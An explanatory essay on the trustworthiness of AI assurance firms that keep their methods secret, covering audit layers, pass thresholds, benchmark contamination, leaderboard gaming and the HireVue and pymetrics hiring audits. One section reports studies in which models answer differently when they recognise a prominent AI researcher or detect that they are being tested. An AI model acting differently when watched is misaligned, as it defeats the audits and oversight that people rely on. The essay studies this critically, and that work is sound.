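# Can AI assurance firms with proprietary, unpublished methods be trusted?

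## What AI assurance firms do and what they keep secret

In AI assurance, someone other than the maker of an AI system gives others grounds for confidence in claims about the system or the company behind it. Such claims might be that a recruitment tool treats men and women alike, that a customer-service agent does not leak account details, or that a company has put someone in charge of AI risk. Companies buy assurance from accounting firms, certification bodies, specialist start-ups and research groups, and pass the reports and certificates on to customers, investors and regulators. Some sellers treat their testing methods as trade secrets.

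A retailer that receives thousands of job applications might want software to rank the résumés. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, used nearly this case to explain that a business might want an AI auditor because it needs to know that the software does not systematically favour or disfavour protected groups. Suppose the vendor hires an outside firm to examine the software, and the vendor's sales team then gives the retailer a ten-page report in which the firm says it found no material bias by sex or ethnicity. The outside firm is the auditor, whether it sells its work as an audit, an evaluation or a certification. The vendor is the auditee, and usually pays for the work. The retailer is a relying party, meaning anyone who acts on the auditor's conclusion. An insurer that uses the report to price the vendor's liability cover is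 also a relying party, as is a regulator who accepts it as evidence.

Four terms recur in AI assurance, and firms use them loosely. An audit checks a system or company against stated requirements, called criteria, and concludes whether it meets them. An evaluation measures what a system does, such as how often it gives a wrong answer, and need not end in a pass or fail. Certification is a statement by an outside body that a system, product or organisation meets a named standard. Accreditation is a statement by a recognised authority that a certifier, inspector or laboratory is competent and impartial for a stated scope. In the UK, that authority is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

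A report's name is a weak guide to the work behind it. Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the accounting-software company Caseware, told the Journal of Accountancy that her company uses the term "evaluation report" because some jurisdictions regulate the term "assurance". Two firms could use different names for identical work for legal reasons, and firms that use the same name could be doing very different work.

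### Who sells it, and who buys

The most recent official count of the market dates from November 2024 and covers only the UK. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes an estimate by the consultancy Frontier Economics that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the country. Together they employed about 12,572 people and produced £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of their output minus what they spent on inputs. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) still uses these figures.

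It would be a mistake to picture 524 independent auditors. The breakdown is:

| Type of supplier | Firms |
| --- | --- |
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms that also sell AI assurance | 182 |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |

The largest group is AI developers. DSIT suggested this is because developers can see how models were developed, while outside firms often cannot. The 84 specialists are mostly very small or small businesses, and contributed about £0.36 billion of the total. A government study in 2023 had found only 17 specialists. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists 161 "UK-based" assurance firms alongside the 524, presumably because the smaller count excludes suppliers based abroad. DSIT also excluded charities, universities and research institutes because they do not sell commercial services, so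 the count includes no non-profit evaluators.

Accounting firms come to AI assurance from financial auditing and already sell a product they can adapt, the System and Organization Controls (SOC) report. An accountant writes one after examining, for example, a cloud provider's internal controls, and the provider's customers then rely on it. EY has been adapting these reports to AI, according to its Americas assurance technology chief in the Journal of Accountancy. The article also presents accountants as the natural AI auditors, but it comes from the American accountants' professional body, whose members would sell the service, so that argument deserves less weight than its description of the products. The other large accounting firms seem to be moving into AI auditing too. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, wrote that the Big Four "are understood" to be launching AI auditing programmes.

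BSI, a competitor of theirs, certifies companies against an international standard for managing AI, which covers a company's own procedures. It also sells a separate service that tests algorithms, models and datasets. A retailer that receives a BSI document about its résumé software would want to know which service the vendor bought, because a company with excellent procedures can still have a biased tool.

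Evaluators of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, form a smaller group, and their work has little in common with much of the assurance that banks and retailers buy. These evaluators test the model itself for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, often before its release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri name Apollo Research and Faculty AI among the organisations that grew up around the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that does such testing, and they mention growing competition from American non-profits.

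DSIT's economic analysis found that most companies using AI assurance want to reduce reputational risk and may not appreciate its other benefits. Law also influences demand, with British buyers increasingly looking to the EU AI Act and New York's bias audit law when they buy assurance. Demand is strongest in sectors that were already used to outside checks, such as financial services and pharmaceuticals. In an early 2025 survey commissioned by BSI, a certifier with a commercial interest in the result, 63% of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them.

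The growth forecasts deserve less weight than the counts. In 2024 DSIT estimated that the UK market could reach £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later the UK government raised its 2035 estimate to over £18.8 billion, provided that barriers to AI adoption fall. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that a range of factors still held back both supply and demand.

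### What "the method" consists of

An auditor's method is everything it does to reach its conclusion. A firm can publish some parts of its method and withhold others, so calling the method proprietary doesn't make clear which parts are secret.

| Layer | In the audit of the résumé tool | What a reader cannot judge without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | No favouring of applicants by sex or ethnicity | Which questions the auditor never asked (age, disability) |
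| Test items | The résumés that the auditor fed to the tool | Whether they resemble real applicants |
| Tools and code | Software that submits résumés and records rankings | Whether a bug produced the result |
| Sampling and scoring rules | How many résumés, for which jobs, and what counts as a favourable ranking | Whether the test could have detected a real difference |
| Thresholds | The largest gap between groups that the auditor accepts | How close the tool came to failing |
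| Raw results | The ranking of every résumé, including failed runs | Whether the conclusion follows from the data |
| Contract terms | Scope, fee, time allowed, and the vendor's rights over the text | Whether the auditor was free to report bad news |

The more mundane layers, such as the pass threshold, can decide the outcome. Suppose the résumé tool shortlists 30% of men and 25% of women with equivalent qualifications, so the women's rate is 0.83 times the men's. The tool passes if the auditor accepts any ratio above 0.80 but fails if the auditor demands 0.90.

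Suppose two other auditors use a statistical rule instead, and report bias only if the gap is too large to attribute to chance at the conventional 5% level. If each tests *n* men's and *n* women's résumés, the standard error of the gap (roughly, how much it would vary by chance from one sample to the next) is √(0.30 × 0.70/*n* + 0.25 × 0.75/*n*). The first auditor tests 100 résumés in each group, so its standard error is about 6.3 percentage points. A gap of 5 points is well within what chance could produce, and the auditor reports no significant bias. The second tests 10,000 in each group, so its standard error is about 0.63 points. The same gap is about eight times the standard error, and the auditor reports bias with great confidence.

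So four auditors have examined one tool for sex bias, and two of them have cleared it. None has lied or made an arithmetical error. A retailer that sees only the criteria and the conclusion cannot tell which of the four it is dealing with. Publishing the criteria alone therefore reveals much less than it seems to.

It is already normal for evaluators to publish some parts of their methods and keep others private. The AI Security Institute's testing framework, Inspect, is open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. An evaluator that runs its tests on Inspect is using a public tool, but can still keep its questions, scoring rules and pass marks secret. The UK government describes BSI's testing service as based on technical standards, including one that covers techniques for measuring bias. A client can buy and read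 that standard, but to repeat the audit it would also need to know which data BSI used and how BSI applied the standard to the system being tested.

Contract terms also affect what gets tested. Supkis Cheek told the Journal of Accountancy that an examination comes after a stage of "scope negotiation", in which the vendor considers its own risks and what it wants to guard against, and that this later helps determine the criteria. This is reasonable because holiday-booking software and surgical software need different tests, but it also means that a vendor worried about how its tool treats older applicants could leave age out. She added that most firms give customers something like a summary SOC 3, the SOC report meant for general circulation. The retailer typically gets this summary but not the record of the negotiation.

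### Two sets of secrets

When a vendor's salesperson says "the details are confidential," they may mean the auditee's secrets or the auditor's. The auditee's secrets are the model's internal parameters, the training data, the instructions that steer the system, customers' records and past incidents. The auditor's are its test items, code, scoring rules and thresholds. The two companies have different reasons for protecting their secrets.

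Auditees withhold much information, even from the auditors they hire. In its roadmap, the UK government reported that assurance providers see lack of access to information as a barrier to effective work. It attributed this to worries about commercial confidentiality, pressure to ship products, ignorance of the risks, and fear of compromising security by sharing too much when there is no agreement on what an auditor needs. An auditor without this access may have no significant secrets of its own. It could publish its whole procedure, which might consist only of reading what the vendor chose to send.

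An auditor can also have full access to a vendor's systems for a month and then refuse to disclose what it did there. A relying party therefore can't infer how much access an auditor had from how open it is about its methods, and has to ask about the two separately. It should also be suspicious when an auditor cites the vendor's confidentiality as the reason for withholding a scoring rule, because the auditor can usually explain how it turns rankings into a score without revealing any of the vendor's code.

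Raw results are harder to classify as the auditor's secret or the vendor's, because the auditor produces them with its own tools but they describe the vendor's product. They may also expose both parties' secrets. For example, a list of the résumés that the vendor's tool misjudged reveals the auditor's test items and the tool's weak points.

### How unsettled the methods are

Secrecy matters more in AI auditing because auditors do not yet use similar methods. A patient rarely asks how a laboratory measures cholesterol, because laboratories measure it in comparable ways and knowing the name of the test is enough.

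The most recent evidence is a scoping review, a study that maps what a body of literature contains. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) collected 4,259 documents on AI auditing and kept the 58 that dealt with system integration audits, which examine not only the model but also how the system's parts, its users and other systems work together. The résumé tool would need such an audit, because its model may score résumés fairly while the software around it garbles foreign qualifications, or recruiters ignore everyone below the top ten.

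Those 58 documents described more than 28 approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 qualities. The average document covered seven qualities, and one listed 18. Technical performance was the most common, appearing in 69% of documents, followed by transparency in 57%. Fairness appeared in 31%. Nearly two-thirds of the documents (65.5%) proposed or conceptualised an approach rather than applying an existing one. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

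More than half of the documents specify no explicit auditor role. Nearly three-quarters use an internal approach, in which people inside the organisation examine its system, and in many cases, Davis and colleagues write, "the auditor effectively becomes the auditee". They compare this with aviation, where certification requires independent external auditors who follow a recognised standard. The AI audits mostly met neither condition.

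In one of their examples, a published audit of melanoma classifiers is presented as an assessment of AI systems, but its measurements, such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that the classifier catches), concern only the model. If specialists can blur this distinction in a scientific article, where reviewers can see the working, a retailer who reads "we audited the system" in a ten-page summary should not assume that the firm assessed more than the model.

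This applies only partly to commercial auditors. Davis and colleagues ran their database searches in November 2024, mostly found academic work, and warn that industry practice may be under-represented. A working audit firm probably has a more settled routine than a researcher with a proposal, but routines can differ between firms, and people in the trade seem to think they do. Mark Thirlwell of BSI spoke of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers and "radically different levels of assessment", though BSI had an interest in raising the alarm because it was launching a standard for AI certifiers that day. The UK government wants the industry to grow and has nothing to gain from criticising it, but it also called the quality of the goods and services on the market "currently unclear". It cited a World Privacy Forum study suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics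 that could result in harm.

In June 2026, techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) announced the launch of a consortium to professionalise AI assurance, chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT. Under the government's plan, such a body would spend its first year writing a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework and mapping the information auditors need, so a common testing method would have to come later.

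### Why careful and careless auditors can look alike

The retailer sees the assurance firm's conclusion but not the work behind it, and usually it cannot tell whether the conclusion is correct. If the résumé tool marks down women, the retailer still sees a shortlist of plausible candidates, so nothing alerts it to the problem. The good candidates whom the tool rejected work elsewhere, so the retailer has no record of how well they would have done, and each of them knows only that one application failed.

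Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 vendors each have a résumé tool, and 20 of the tools have a serious bias. A careful auditor examines all 100, catches 18 of the biased tools and wrongly fails 4 of the 80 sound ones. It issues 78 clean reports, of which 2 are wrong, so a tool with a clean report from this firm has about a 3% chance of being biased. A careless auditor examines the same tools, catches 4 of the biased ones and wrongly fails none. It issues 96 clean reports, of which 16 are wrong, so the chance is about 17%, compared with the 20% that the retailer faced with no report at all. The two firms' clean reports can be identical except for the logo.

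The careless firm looks better to vendors. It charges less because it does less work, and 96 of its 100 clients are satisfied. Even a vendor with a sound tool has some reason to prefer it, since the careful firm might fail the tool by mistake. The careful firm has to charge more to cover its extra work, and vendors will pay the higher fee only if their customers value its report more, which customers won't do if they can't tell the two firms' reports apart. The careful firm then has to cut its testing, find clients who want accurate results for their own use, or lose business.

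The market figures cannot confirm this argument from incentives, because they count firms and jobs rather than missed faults. There are also reasons to expect careful audits. Some vendors want to find their bugs before their customers do. A bank with its own data scientists can retest a tool on its own records. A large accounting firm risks its reputation, though only if someone discovers the error. Still, what is known about buyers fits the pessimistic version fairly well. If most companies buy assurance to protect their reputation, as DSIT found, then a clean report from a respectable-looking firm gives them much of what they want, even if the report is wrong. The members of the public in DSIT's focus groups judged whether to trust a technology by brand familiarity, word of mouth and certification marks, all of which a careless auditor can acquire.

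Publishing the method would not fix this by itself, because most retailers could not assess two hundred pages of sampling rules and would not try. But a rival auditor, a regulator, or a journalist who consulted a statistician could assess them, and the careless firm would have to consider that when it decided how many résumés to test.

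## Deciding which secrets are justified

Auditors who have to justify a secret method usually start with their test items, and the case for keeping those secret is strong. A vendor that knows which 200 résumés the auditor will use can adjust its tool to rank those 200 fairly without changing how it treats other applicants. The audit would then measure how well the vendor had prepared. But a firm that calls its whole methodology proprietary extends this argument to its pass mark, its scoring rules and the scope of its work, where it is much weaker.

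### When test items leak

Programming tests for language models show the damage done when models know the answers in advance. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems, each of which asks a model to fix a real bug in public software. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and abandoned it 18 months later. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for traces of the answers. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original human fix or details of the problem word for word, and Google's model needed only the task's ID to do so.

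OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found that 82 of them (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely hard or impossible to solve, usually because the automatic checks tested for something not stated in the problem. Yet by September 2026 the top score on the full set was 97%, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). A model with that score failed 15 problems, so it passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Good guesses could explain some of those passes, but for many it seems more likely that the model had seen the answer.

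It is harder to say how much leakage adds to a score. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had reported results level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) used a suite that it had fixed in advance and that included non-public tests, and found that the model performed like one about eight months old. DeepSeek's model trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified (74% to 79%) but by 16 on PortBench, an unpublished programming test that CAISI wrote (44% to 60%). Leakage may not fully explain the difference, because PortBench tests a different skill, translating programs from one language to another, and DeepSeek's model may be worse at it. Outsiders could not check this because CAISI had not yet published a full description of PortBench.

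A cleaner comparison splits one set of tasks in two and publishes half. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) does this with 1,000 tasks in which models have to use outside software. Most of the 20 models scored higher on the public half, with gaps ranging from −0.8 to +9.6 percentage points. OpenAI's models averaged +8.4 and open-source models +3.8. If the public half were simply easier, every model should have gained about the same amount. The uneven gaps therefore hint at leakage, but the paper treats them as a reason to investigate, not as proof. *GIM* (2026), another benchmark, shows practically no difference between public and private questions across 47 model configurations, perhaps because its public questions were too new for anyone to have trained on them.

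The effect also varies from test to test. *BenchChecker* (2026) removes contaminated problems from two programming leaderboards and recalculates the scores of the top ten entries. The largest drop was 11.8% of the original score on SWE-bench Verified and 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) finds that most public models gain by similar amounts, so their ranking holds. That would reassure someone choosing the best of five models, but not a retailer whose auditor compares one résumé tool with a fixed pass mark, since any inflation could let a bad tool pass.

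All these figures come from public benchmarks, and a commercial auditor shows its test items to far fewer people. But if the résumé tool runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor can log every résumé the auditor submits. After the first audit, the items are still secret from rival auditors and journalists, who might find mistakes in them, but no longer from the vendor, which has the strongest reason to exploit them. An auditor that hides its items to keep vendors from preparing for them should therefore write new ones for each audit, and it could then publish the old ones.

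### Danger and cost

Some test items are themselves dangerous. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen may come with a marking guide that lists the correct steps, and a cybersecurity test may include a working attack on software that people still use. In these cases the auditor has to keep even part of its scoring rule secret, because that part contains the answer. The auditor can still report a good deal about the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists 28 criteria for developers' reports, on the premise that existing reports often give outsiders too little information to judge the quality of the work. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reports that developers also share details with chosen outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes, so an auditor could let an inspector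 see a dangerous test in confidence.

The commercial argument for secrecy is that nobody will pay to build what competitors can copy for free. If an auditor spends £500,000 on a library of realistic résumés and publishes it, a rival can download it the next day and sell the same audit for less. Next time, neither firm may bother to build one. This would hurt a small specialist more than a large accounting firm, which can also use its reputation to win clients. The argument is a good reason to keep code and test libraries secret, but not the pass mark, because none of the £500,000 was spent on choosing the number 0.80.

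### Errors that stay hidden

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set that the data company Scale AI had designed to guard against leaks. *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) divides its problems into 731 public ones, 276 from start-ups' private code that Scale cannot legally release, and 858 that Scale holds back to detect overfitting (doing well only on problems that a model has practised). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public problems, in which AI agents under human supervision judged 27.4% to be broken and software engineers 34.1%. Some problems rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones.

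OpenAI could find these faults because it could read the problems. The 858 held-back problems mirror the public ones, so they probably have faults at a similar rate, but outsiders cannot look for them. Careful firms can miss faults too. Three experts reviewed every problem in SWE-bench Verified before OpenAI released it, yet dozens of bad ones remained.

Hidden scoring rules also cause problems. *MCP-Atlas* used three AI models to grade the same answers. Each tested model's score varied by 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points depending on the grader, and one model ranked second, third or fifth. If an auditor won't disclose who or what graded the answers, a vendor that passed by three points might have failed with a different grader, and nobody can compare its score with one from another auditor.

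### Secrets that only some people share

A private test set is fair only if it is hidden from every company whose models it tests. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI announced in November 2024. In December, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model, and Epoch did not disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the work.

The full arrangement came out in January 2025, after complaints from researchers and from the mathematicians who had written the problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finishing. For those 50, it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models, but could not show the problems to anyone else without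 OpenAI's written permission. Epoch had needed OpenAI's permission even to disclose the company's involvement.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. In a reply to the online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. But OpenAI had most of the answers to a test its own models took, and everyone else had to rely on that agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but wrote that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on the held-back set. That set offered limited protection, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them. Epoch now lists its funders publicly, with amounts and dates.

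Access to results can also be unequal. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site ranks the models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests and found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model, and that the site published a score only for the version they released. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

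Chance alone gives such a developer an advantage. Each score includes some random error because the number of votes is limited. If a developer submits *N* equally strong versions and keeps the highest score, that score will exceed the model's true strength by *c* × *σ* on average, where *σ* is the standard error of one score and *c* grows with *N*, from about 0.56 for two versions to about 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 21 points. If these are the usual 95% margins, *σ* is about 11, and the best of 27 identical versions would score about 22 points too high on average. In their experiment, four other models scored between the two identical ones, which were only 17 points apart.

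Arena, the organisation that runs the site, disputes much of this. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain fades as new votes arrive. It also says that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. Arena correctly objects that the two scores for the identical model lie within each other's margins of error, but a developer who picks the higher score is exploiting that kind of random variation.

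Singh and several co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Their simulations are also hard to reconcile, since one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions and another gives about 50 from 20. The direction of the bias is therefore clear, but not its size. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first replies didn't address the unpublished scores of the withdrawn versions, which interested him most. Arena has since promised that if a developer tested more than 10 versions in parallel, it will label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes have come in.

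An auditor's client could use the same trick. Suppose a biased résumé tool has a 10% chance of passing any one audit by luck. If the vendor has ten slightly different versions audited, there is a 65% chance that at least one will pass (1 − 0.9¹⁰, if the results are independent), and the vendor can show customers only the best report. Even if the auditor published all its code, the retailer would still be misled unless it also learned how many versions the auditor had tested.

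### When the model recognises the auditor

In August 2026 the non-profit AI lab Transluce reported that models respond differently depending on who seems to be using them. *User awareness in frontier models*, by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, tested Anthropic's Claude on the same tasks while changing the user's name, email address and background across 280 identities, including ordinary Americans, film stars and well-known people in AI. When the user seemed to be one of the well-known AI people, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said it would, and graded other answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. A few individuals had much larger effects. When the user seemed to be the researcher who leads Claude's character training, Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 percentage points less often.

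Zhong and colleagues then compared that researcher with ordinary users across 24 models from several developers, and 22 of the models reported lower confidence. The newest Claude and GPT models almost never mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Scientific American that the field doesn't really know how to solve this, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

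An auditor that tests from a recognisable company account may therefore get answers that ordinary customers would not. This is a reason to use ordinary-looking accounts and keep them secret until the audit is over. The finding adds little to the case for hiding test items, because every identity got the same tasks, and secret tasks would presumably have produced the same shifts. A model may also recognise a test it has never seen. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* covers an earlier study in which models picked up on clues such as formatting. Zhong and colleagues measured effects that were small on average, and much of their study concerned Claude's predictions about itself, so it remains unclear whether these effects would change an audit's result.

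### Working in the open

Some auditors could publish nearly everything. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University set five requirements for an assurance process. It should examine both how people built a system and what the system does. It should cover every stage of the system's life and everyone involved, from managers to affected communities. It should also give the assessor clear instructions, lead to concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works. The team then put a complete process online: a chart of who is responsible for what, interview questions for each group, a grid for scoring the system against good practice, and a report template.

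The team tried the process on a large company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and interviewed six experts. The team reports that the process was usable in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. This evidence is encouraging but thin, as the team accepts, and two trials run by the designers cannot establish what share of problems the process detects.

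A firm that published its procedure would lose exclusive use of its checklist, and a vendor's staff could rehearse answers to the interview questions. Rehearsal would be of limited help, because the assessor also examines data, models and experimental results. The firm would keep its experienced staff, its reputation and any test data it had built. Accounting firms already sell audits under published standards, so a public procedure need not ruin the business. A firm whose main product is a library of hidden attacks on chatbots would lose much more, and the Carnegie Mellon trials provide no evidence that it could publish those attacks safely.

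### Which secrets to accept

| Layer | Best reason to withhold it | Least the auditor should disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria | Almost none | All of them |
| Test items | Vendors can prepare for them, and some are dangerous | Number, origin, a few examples, and who has seen the rest |
| Tools and code | They are costly to build and cheap to copy | What each tool does, and any public tools used |
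| Sampling and scoring rules | A marking guide may contain dangerous answers | How the auditor chose the items, who or what graded the answers, and how grades became a score |
| Thresholds | Vendors could aim just above them | The pass mark and the system's score |
| Raw results | They can expose test items and the system's weak points | Totals with margins of error, and the number of versions and runs |
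| Contract terms | Fees and business plans are sensitive | Scope, exclusions, and the vendor's rights over the text |
| Error rates | They could show vendors which faults slip through | Detection and false alarm rates for each broad kind of fault |

Auditors have less reason to hide their pass marks than their test items. A vendor that aims just above a published pass mark may seem to be gaming the audit, but if it gets there by treating women more equally, the audit has worked. If the result is still unfair, the auditor should raise the mark. But a vendor that knows the test items can pass without improving its tool.

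AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots from the industry association MLCommons, already separates secret from public material in roughly this way. It has one set of hidden prompts and another for practice, and it publishes its definitions of 12 kinds of hazard, its guidance on what counts as a bad answer and its five-grade scale (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*). Some commercial assessors want similar openness. Desai (2026, *Schellman CEO*), who runs an assurance firm and would probably gain from stricter rules, argues that assessors should use defined criteria and explain their methods.

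If an auditor won't release its test résumés, the retailer can accept that as long as it learns how many there were, where they came from and who has seen them. The auditor could also publish a cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital seal, to show that it didn't change the résumés later. Refusing to disclose the criteria, the scoring rule, the error rates or the scope is much harder to defend. An auditor that doesn't know its error rates should say it hasn't measured them, rather than call them confidential.

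## Reading an assurance report when the method is withheld

If the auditor will not explain its scoring and the retailer has only the ten-page report on the résumé tool, the retailer can still check what the auditor concluded, which version of the tool the conclusion covers, which criteria the auditor used, what it left out, whose data it relied on, and what kind of engagement it was. Two 2020 audits of American hiring software show how much these details matter. New York City has since required employers to post audit results, which provides more examples to learn from.

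### The claim and the date

In January 2021, HireVue, whose software scores job applicants' video interviews, announced the results of an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. HireVue (2021) quoted ORCAA as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias.

HireVue added the square brackets, which changed the meaning. In ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), the sentence begins "The assessments", which refers to the one product ORCAA had examined, a set of ready-made tests for students and other early-career candidates. HireVue named this product in its press release but called it "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business.

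A relying party should therefore find the auditor's own wording and ignore the vendor's version of it. HireVue made this awkward. In *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021), Engler accused the company of misrepresenting its audit, but he could download the report only after agreeing not to share it, so he could not quote the passages that supported him. HireVue's chief executive rejected the accusation in VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*. The company also told The Markup, for *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), that it had been transparent because it had made the report publicly available.

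The product on sale may also differ from the one that was tested. ORCAA examined HireVue's software in April and May 2020, and HireVue announced the result the following January. In between, HireVue changed the software to score very short answers such as "I don't know", which it had previously passed to human reviewers, and made its models less sensitive to the choice between synonyms. ORCAA took HireVue's word that it had made these changes. The retailer should look for the version number and the dates of testing, which may be much earlier than the date on the cover, and ask the vendor what has changed since.

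### Criteria, scope and exclusions

ORCAA's report is fairly specific about criteria. It describes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb under which American regulators generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of discriminatory impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. HireVue accepted a ratio above 0.8 if the sample had at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. It also tested whether chance could explain the gap, and would not release an assessment that failed both tests.

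But these were HireVue's rules for HireVue's own tests. ORCAA's report gives the ratio that would have worried HireVue, but no measured ratio for any group. ORCAA's own work was to read HireVue's documents and interview people with a stake in the software, including HireVue's staff, a client, and organisations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates. It then mapped their concerns onto a grid and discussed with HireVue which to address first. ORCAA described the process as "an extended conversation". The Markup reported that ORCAA had not examined the code or the training data, though HireVue's chief data scientist said the company had not limited ORCAA's access.

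The conversation prompted a useful analysis, which found that the software was setting aside answers from some ethnic groups more often than others. HireVue says it closed that gap. But most readers would take "work as advertised" to mean that scores are fair, and interviews and documents are weak evidence of that. ORCAA also excluded HireVue's custom assessments, which predict things like a candidate's future sales. According to Engler, the audit did not cover the assessments that had drawn criticism.

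*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes a Northeastern University team's audit of pymetrics, a start-up that asks job applicants to play 12 short games and looks for those who play like a client's best employees. The company said that every model it deployed had passed the four-fifths test. The team read the source code to see whether it applied the test correctly, then fed it manipulated data to try to get a biased model through, but could not. They also found that the software did not prevent a pymetrics employee from uploading an untested model. The company relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee. The team considered this safeguard reasonable.

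Wilson and colleagues list ten things they did not cover, including whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. They also agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of sex and race. That last exclusion could hide a serious problem. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a tool selects 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women. Men and women each have a selection rate of 50%, as do Black and white applicants, so both ratios are 1.0, but the tool selects Black women at only two-thirds the rate of white women.

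A long list of exclusions shows the retailer which checks it still has to make. A report with no exclusions is more worrying, since no auditor tests everything.

### Who supplied the data and who paid

The team auditing pymetrics received seven completed files showing how the company's data scientists had built and tested models. pymetrics picked five of them at random from the previous six months, and a sixth because the client had wanted unusual changes. Only the seventh came with its datasets. The auditors assumed that pymetrics had drawn the sample in good faith. They later watched an employee build and deploy a model, to confirm that the files matched normal practice. A live demonstration would probably expose an out-of-date file, but not a vendor determined to deceive. The auditors also could not directly check whether the past players used in pymetrics' bias tests resembled the people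 who would apply for a given job.

The vendor paid in both cases. Pymetrics paid Northeastern through a research grant, in full, before the team delivered its findings. The team kept the right to publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson has posted the contract, the budget, his own non-compete agreement and a lightly redacted final report online in *Algorithm Audits*. In Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler judged the pymetrics audit much more thorough than ORCAA's.

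Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, use the pymetrics audit by Wilson and colleagues as their main example of research with a conflict of interest. They object that pymetrics funded the work and agreed its scope, and that four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, including its chief executive. Wilson and colleagues had written that the company's staff did not materially author or alter the audit's methods or results. Few commercial reports include enough detail for critics to raise such objections, but this team published the terms of the audit, so readers can weigh the dispute.

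Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, an organisation that trains AI auditors, was harsher about both vendors' reports. He told HR Brew that without common standards they were "a consulting gig" rather than audits (*What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean*, 2022).

### What kind of engagement it was

Accountants have names for how much work lies behind a conclusion, and some AI auditors borrow them.

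| Kind of engagement | What the auditor does | What it might write about the résumé tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable assurance | Gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely | "In our opinion, the tool meets the stated criteria in all material respects." |
| Limited assurance | Does much less, often mainly asking questions and looking for odd figures | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the tool fails the criteria." |
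| Agreed-upon procedures | Carries out steps that the client has agreed to and reports the findings | "We submitted 500 matched pairs of résumés. The tool ranked the man higher in 270." |

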